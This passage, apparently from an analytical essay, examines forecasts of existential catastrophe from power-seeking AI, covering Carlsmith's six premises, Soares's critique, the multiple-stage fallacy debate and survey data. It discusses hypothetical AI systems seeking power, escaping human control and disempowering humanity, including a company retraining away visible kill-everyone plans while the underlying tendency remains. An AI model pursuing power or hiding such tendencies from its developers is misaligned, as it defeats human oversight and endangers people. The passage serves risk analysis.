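If survival is certain when all three conditions hold and 30% likely otherwise, the total chance of survival is 0.225 + (0.775 × 0.30), or 46%. Slightly more than half of that comes from worlds where at least one condition fails. To reach Carlsmith's 95%, survival would have to be about 94% likely in those worlds, and the three conditions would then hardly matter.

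The 2070 deadline in Soares's example is also a problem, because humanity does not need to solve alignment by then if nobody can yet build a dangerous AI. Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that nobody could, which is already more than the example's 22.5%, so he could not accept the example even if he thought every APS system would lead to catastrophe. On Soares's timelines, the chance is 15%.

Carlsmith was also unsure what it would mean to assign a probability to the claim that humanity "needs" all three. If the claim means that the risk is close to 100% without them, he would be estimating the probability of one of his own probabilities, which he disliked. He suggested instead asking how likely he was to become confident, after more thought, that all three were necessary.

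Soares gave a much fuller account of what survival requires in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted in July 2022. He put the risk above 90% "in our lifetimes". He thinks survival is a small target, and complained that people thought he meant catastrophe was. For humanity to survive, he argues, there must be some way of using AI that stops anyone else from destroying the world, and a leading organisation must know of it and have time to carry it out. Researchers must foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work without a real AGI to study. The organisation must also tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, without leaking its technology. He calls ruin disjunctive because any of many separate failures could cause it.

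Soares expected readers to accuse him of the same fallacy in reverse, and he accepted that his conditions are correlated. A civilisation that can solve one of these problems can probably solve others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. That chance cannot fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, however many conditions he lists. He thinks humanity is deeply incompetent, citing the US government's ban on private COVID testing early in the pandemic. He also admits that some conditions can make up for others, so that a very good technical solution might reduce the need for coordination. Alex Lintz's *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe*, a model loosely inspired by a conversation with Soares, explicitly allows for this, as it requires only "some sufficient combination" of success in technical research, deployment decisions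 and coordination.

Soares does not assign probabilities to the individual conditions or multiply them. His estimate depends largely on a judgement about one shared cause, general competence, which is how he thinks such estimates should work. The long list of conditions makes the danger vivid but adds little to his estimate. A commenter called titotal pointed out that the list also omits a condition for ruin, because Soares treats it as nearly certain that a misaligned AI would defeat humanity without stating this as a premise. Carlsmith states it as his fifth premise and gives it 40%. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, answered that human brains did not evolve to do science and that machines could be far better at it. He noted that a professional last beat a leading AI at the board game Go only a year after an AI first beat a professional.

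The EA Forum post *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* classifies Carlsmith's model as conjunctive and Soares's as disjunctive, and describes both as simplifications. A risk can combine the two structures, as when a disaster could happen if two conditions are met together or if a third is met on its own.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, had a related complaint about its framing. He wanted forecasters to ask how humanity could reach a stable position in which nobody will deploy an AI that disempowers it. This is similar to how players of strategy board games often think about "win conditions", positions from which they are likely to win. Lifland thought Carlsmith's premises led readers to think about one system or group of systems and to neglect how many developers there might be. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of deploying a catastrophic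 system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 65%.

Carlsmith replied that a forecast of reaching a good future would be too broad, because it would also have to cover the misuse of aligned AI, mediocre outcomes and risks unrelated to AI. He agreed that humanity needs to reach a state where nobody deploys such systems, and that his report could have emphasised this more. Lifland accepted that those other risks were outside the report's scope but still wanted to know which states would be stable.

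### Disagreements about the facts

When Bensinger raised the multiple-stage fallacy in the spring of 2021, Carlsmith predicted that his critics would disagree with his premises more than with his method. He doubted that many people who rejected his conclusion would accept his individual probabilities. Soares's figures support this prediction, since he assigned his own probabilities to Carlsmith's premises and got 77%. Soares also described their factual disagreements as significant and discussed them before the style of argument.

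As the table at the start of this section shows, Soares and Carlsmith differ most on the consequences of deployment. Adopting Soares's figure for that premise alone would raise Carlsmith's three-premise total from 4.55% to 22%. Adopting only his figure for the difficulty of alignment would raise it to 12%, and adopting only his figure for timelines would raise it to 6%. Carlsmith explained that he gave more weight to optimistic possibilities on many separate questions, and that this "adds up" when Soares is above 90% on each. This reasoning is mistaken only if Carlsmith's doubts are unjustified or overlap more than he allowed, though Soares could call it an instance of the multiple-stage fallacy.

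On timelines, Soares argued that AI had plausibly come further since 1970 than it still had to go. Sceptics had once pointed to image recognition and Go as things AI could not do, but by 2021 they struggled to name equally specific obstacles. Carlsmith replied that a field can make impressive progress for 50 years and still be less than halfway to its goal, and he thought this plausible for simulating a human brain. Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070.

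Soares thought humanity could fail even if alignment was not extraordinarily difficult, because solving it might take longer than the gap between the first team building a sufficiently capable AI and somebody deploying one. He expected that period to be chaotic. For example, a company might find its AI drawing up plans to kill everyone and retrain it until the plans no longer appeared, without removing the underlying tendency. Carlsmith thought the head of a company who saw such plans would react much more strongly. He also expected developers to have years of experience with similar systems by then, and to extend their use gradually while learning from what went wrong.

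Soares also drew on evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who reproduced, yet humans invented condoms. He took this as evidence that training a system hard towards a goal does not ensure that it adopts the goal. Carlsmith considered the example weak evidence about what happens when intelligent developers are actively trying to prevent such a failure.

Soares's and Carlsmith's numbers differ most on what happens after deployment, largely because they disagree about warning shots, which are early failures serious enough to alarm people but still leave them able to respond. Soares thinks few AI systems would be capable of a trillion dollars of damage but incapable of killing everyone, and that capabilities could pass through that range very quickly, perhaps in a weekend. If he is right, Carlsmith's fifth premise follows almost automatically from the fourth.

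Soares also expects people to waste any warning they get. He called COVID a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and predicted that governments would still not ban gain-of-function research, which can involve making viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this "fairly compelling", but pointed to the strong reactions to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He imagined an AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon before humanity regains control by turning off the internet. After that, he could readily imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares agreed that such an event might change people's minds, but he did not expect it to happen, because the AI would have to be dangerous enough to do all that and still weak enough to lose.

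## Whether the method biases the estimate, and what it makes visible

The claim that staged estimates come out too low is partly about how people behave, so evidence could settle it. The ideal test would compare many staged forecasts with what later happened, which nobody can do for AI catastrophes. A weaker test is to ask people who made staged estimates for a direct estimate of the conclusion, and check whether it is higher than the product of their stage probabilities. A gap would show that their estimates are inconsistent, but the error could be in the direct estimate. Costello and Watts (2017) note in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* that people commit the conjunction fallacy at rates of 80% or more for some events, although they rarely do for others.

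### Experiments on split forecasts

Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability forecasts*, compared 36 people's direct estimates of the probability of combined real-world events with estimates computed from the separate and conditional probabilities. The computed forecasts were no better calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance, for example, came no closer to happening 30% of the time. They were also no better at separating events that happened from events that did not. This is evidence against splitting as a way to improve forecasts, but it does not establish a downward bias, because badly calibrated forecasts can be too high or too low.

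*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) reports more favourable results. Participants answered questions about politics, products and sports, and the researchers combined their separate judgements in four ways. Three of these methods predicted better than direct estimates, while the fourth gave forecasts that were too extreme. The combined forecasts seemed to help most on difficult questions. However, the methods use models of how an opponent chooses between actions, so they differ quite a bit from multiplying the probabilities of six premises.

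An online review, *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, looked for experiments on Carlsmith's kind of calculation, in which a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of yes-or-no premises, and found very little. Most of the successes it cites involve time series such as sales figures, which forecasters can split into a trend and a seasonal pattern. It quotes a 2006 survey in which Lawrence and colleagues thought many proposals for splitting rested on "an act of faith". They also warned that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when the extra questions tire people out. Carlsmith's premises include a very unfamiliar question, whether a trillion dollars of AI damage would grow into the disempowerment of humanity.

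The review proposes a small experiment in which four forecasters make 70 forecasts in under six hours, using stages for a random subset of them. A commenter pointed out that splitting a question makes people think about it longer, so any benefit might come from the extra effort.

A good experiment also has to keep the answers apart. A forecaster who remembers the parts can adjust the whole to match, as Carlsmith did deliberately when he wrote his alternative versions. *Latent Coherence* (2026) describes a test of AI language models that avoids this by asking for each probability in a separate conversation. The researchers ask for the probability of an event X, the probability of each possible state of some background factor Z, and the probability of X given each state. They then compare the direct answer with

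P(X) = the sum, over every state z, of P(Z = z) × P(X | Z = z)

The sum covers every state, so it leaves out no routes to X, and any gap in this test must come from the probabilities themselves. The test therefore separates two of Yudkowsky's alleged errors from the third, missing routes. Carlsmith's product is like a single term of such a sum, so it can leave out routes.

### Correlations among the reviewers

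The writer who was 75% confident that staged estimates are systematically too low also looked for evidence in the reviews of Carlsmith's report. Several reviewers had given their own probabilities for the six premises. The writer converted these to log-odds, a scale that spreads out probabilities close to 0% and 100%, and measured how strongly the reviewers' answers to each pair of premises were correlated.

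The correlations were mostly positive. Reviewers who thought alignment would be hard also tended to think that AI failures would grow until they disempowered humanity, perhaps because they expected sudden jumps in AI capabilities. Reviewers who gave the incentives premise a higher probability also tended to give a higher one to the premise about a trillion dollars of damage, which the writer attributed to a general belief that society copes badly with powerful incentives. The writer warned readers to put almost no trust in these results. The correlations are not independent, so the simple significance test in the post is invalid, and Soares's answers covered three premises and had to be converted to six.

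Better data of this kind still wouldn't show that any reviewer had conditioned badly, because a reviewer who expects sudden jumps should, quite consistently, give high probabilities to both of the premises that jumps affect. The correlations matter more to a reader who doesn't know which reviewer to believe. That reader is in the same position as the forecaster in the two-worlds example, and will get too low an answer by averaging the reviewers' probabilities for each premise and then multiplying the averages.

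The writer thinks underestimated correlation is a bigger problem than missing routes, because most AI catastrophes would satisfy Carlsmith's premises anyway. The exception is the premise that alignment is difficult, since people might lose control to a large network of individually aligned AI systems. On correlation, the post compares the forecaster to a trader who loses money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday, the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even if the reasons for each trade were unrelated.

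The post also cites a mathematical result showing that if a simple procedure keeps producing true statements, an idealised reasoner eventually becomes almost certain of the next one. The result concerns what happens as the number of statements grows without limit, so it doesn't determine how much five true premises should raise the probability of a sixth.

### The superforecasters' answers

In October 2023 Carlsmith published *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which reports a study by the forecasting company Good Judgment. Open Philanthropy, his employer, paid for the study. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, reviewed his report and assigned probabilities to its premises. They first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. The figures below are medians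 of their final answers.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% |
| More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.2% |
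| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' overall estimate is about five times the product of their medians. This gap could arise even if every forecaster were consistent, so it doesn't necessarily show the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose three forecasters judge three premises, and each gives 100% to a different premise and 10% to the other two. The median for every premise is 10%, so the medians multiply to 0.1%, but each forecaster's own product is 1%.

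The survey described the multiple-stage fallacy, then asked forecasters whether the product of their stage probabilities differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. Carlsmith's post does not report their answers, so the study's published totals don't show whether the method biased the estimates.

The superforecasters also answered two separate questions, giving a 40% chance that AGI would arrive by 2070 and a 6% chance that, if it did, out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than twice their 1%, with two stages instead of six. But the comparison is rough, because the later deadline allows another 130 years for the catastrophe, AGI is defined differently from an APS system, and these figures are also medians.

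### Bates's survey and simulation

Bates did collect both kinds of estimate for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the grant-maker Future Fund. The survey had 42 respondents from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates adapted Carlsmith's premises by assuming that somebody invents AGI, dropping the 2070 deadline, and adding a premise that nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task.

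The average direct estimate of catastrophe was 23.2%, and the product of the six average answers was 18.7%. For the experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Bates considered these close enough to show that the respondents were consistent. The products are still lower than the direct estimates, by about a fifth and a quarter respectively, which is the direction Yudkowsky would predict. But the effect is far too small to explain the difference between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%.

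Some of the gap may have nothing to do with the fallacy. The direct question also covered catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, so its answer should be higher. Bates also averaged the answers to each premise before multiplying, which can lower the product. Suppose one person gives 90% to each of two premises and another gives 30% to each. Multiplying each person's answers gives 81% and 9%, which average 45%, but averaging first gives 60% for each premise and a product of 36%. Another feature of the survey may have narrowed the gap. The same people answered both kinds of question, and thinking about the premises may have pulled their direct estimates towards the product.

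The headline result is much lower, at 1.6%. It comes from a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used to argue that we should not be surprised to see no alien civilisations. Bates ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked a random respondent's answer to each of the six premises and multiplied the answers together. A single low answer makes the product small, and high answers elsewhere cannot make up for it because no probability can exceed 100%. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while around 5% gave a risk of at least 50%. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the simulation results.

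This wide spread does not make catastrophe less likely. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 40%, the overall estimate should be the ordinary average, 20.5%. The geometric mean would be 6.3%. A critic of the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, questioned this step. Bates drew the answers independently, so the ordinary average of the simulations should be close to 18.7%, the product Bates started with. Bates concedes that people could dispute whether 1.6% is a fair betting probability.

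Independent draws also lose any tendency for people who worry about one premise to worry about others, because each simulation combines different people's answers. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". If the respondents were divided like the two worlds in the earlier example, mixing their answers at random would lower the average from 29.6% to 7.8%.

Bates also merged some premises, leaving four, and the geometric mean hardly changed. But Bates calculated the merged figures by multiplying the answers people had already given. Testing whether people give lower estimates when asked six questions rather than four would require asking a new group the four questions.

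### What separate numbers make visible

Carlsmith wrote that a possible bias in one method does not show that another is better. He also defended his six numbers as a way of communicating his best guesses and "facilitating productive disagreement". Someone who gives only a total of 5% might be assuming that AI will take a long time to arrive, or that governments will respond well to early failures, and a critic cannot tell which assumption to dispute. Carlsmith thought it could be valuable to expand the argument into many more premises, to expose requirements hidden inside the existing ones, but he did not attempt it.

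The separate answers show where the superforecasters, who put the risk at 1%, disagreed with Carlsmith, who put it at 5%. Despite their lower overall estimate, their first three answers multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. Their last three multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%. They thought dangerous systems were more likely to be tempting to deploy than he did, and far less likely to do enormous damage or escape human control.

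They also disagree with him about whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, a question Carlsmith considers substantially philosophical. This is a small part of the disagreement, because replacing their 40% with his 95% raises their product only from 0.2% to 0.5%. Carlsmith could therefore concentrate on their reasons for doubting the damage and disempowerment premises. He said the written arguments he had read had not moved him much, although the lower numbers made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view.

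Published premises also let readers check what other people say about them. Bates thought the gap between the experts and the whole sample came almost entirely from the disempowerment premise, to which the experts gave 75.9% and the whole sample 57.0%. Changing only that figure raises the whole sample's product from 18.7% to 24.9%. This closes a little over half of the gap with the experts' 29.6%, so the other premises matter more than Bates suggested.

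But visible probabilities can still all be wrong in the same direction. If each of the six is a tenth lower than it should be, the product is 47% too low, and a critic who examines any one of them will disagree with it only slightly. Lifland also worried, in *Eli’s review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, that the framing "may systematically bias Joe, reviewers and readers" towards low estimates. If he is right, agreement among people who answered the same six questions is weak evidence that their answers are correct.

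### The 2025 dispute over incentives

In a 2025 online discussion about moderates and radicals in AI safety, Yudkowsky cited Carlsmith's 5% as a moderate belief that looked absurd in retrospect. He said it involved only an 80% chance that "anyone would even try to build agentic AI". A respondent said this was false. Carlsmith's premise concerns strong incentives, which is a higher bar than somebody trying, and APS systems, which are defined much more strictly than "agentic AI". Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

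The same respondent agreed with him that the report suffers from the multiple-stage fallacy, arguing that it misses some routes to an AI takeover because a takeover could easily happen without strong incentives to build APS systems.

The respondent put the incentives premise at about 90%. Another participant offered to bet against that, and suggested that spending more than $1 billion a year towards the goal should count as strong incentives. The respondent had in mind much larger incentives at the time when APS systems become feasible. By then, another design that narrowly misses the definition might be more competitive. On reflection, the respondent thought 95% might be closer.

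Because Carlsmith stated his premises separately, anyone could look up the 80% and the definitions and see that Yudkowsky had misdescribed them. But this didn't help people decide whether the premise had come true. The report doesn't specify how strong the incentives must be, as one participant complained, and Carlsmith had acknowledged that his premises were too imprecise for a prediction market. Raising the disputed 80% also has little effect on the product, which goes from 5.1% to 5.8% if the premise is given 90%, and to 6.1% if it is given 95%.

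### Updating the first two premises

Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise now looks much too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), one AI system outranks superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, and 17 entries outrank them on a preliminary leaderboard for questions drawn from datasets. Accurate forecasting requires a good model of the world, which is close to what Carlsmith meant by strategic awareness. Forecasting is also useful in business, military and political strategy, which he listed among the tasks that confer power. The benchmark does not test whether a system makes and carries out plans, but more than 40 years remain before the deadline, so a probability close to 100% is reasonable.

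The incentives premise deserves a similar figure. The participants in the 2025 discussion seemed to agree that people would already pay more than $50 billion for a powerful APS system. The remaining doubt, of 5% or 10%, was about whether a different kind of system would be more competitive.

| Change to Carlsmith's 2021 figures | Product |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Incentives at 100% | 6.4% |
| APS systems and incentives both at 100% | 9.9% |
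| The same, with the next three premises a fifth higher (48%, 78% and 48%) | 17.1% |

Even if both premises were certain, the product would still fall just short of the "above 10%" estimate that Carlsmith adopted in 2022. By then, he had also become more worried about several of the later premises.

Critics would say that the probabilities of the later premises also have to rise, as in the last row, where the increases are only illustrative. But Carlsmith estimated those probabilities on the assumption that the first two premises were true, so finding out that they are true doesn't by itself give a reason to change the later estimates. Those estimates should rise if he didn't take the assumption seriously enough, which is the error Yudkowsky put first.

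Carlsmith's probabilities for the later premises should also change if the way the earlier premises came true is itself informative. His figures had to cover every arrival date up to 2070. If APS systems arrive early, the probabilities should rise, because people have less time to solve alignment beforehand and there are more years left in which a failure could happen and grow. Experience with the systems could lower them, for example if developers found that ordinary training reliably prevents power-seeking.

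The same update hardly changes the superforecasters' estimate. Setting their first two premises to 100% raises the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.3%, because they had already given those premises 80% and 90%.
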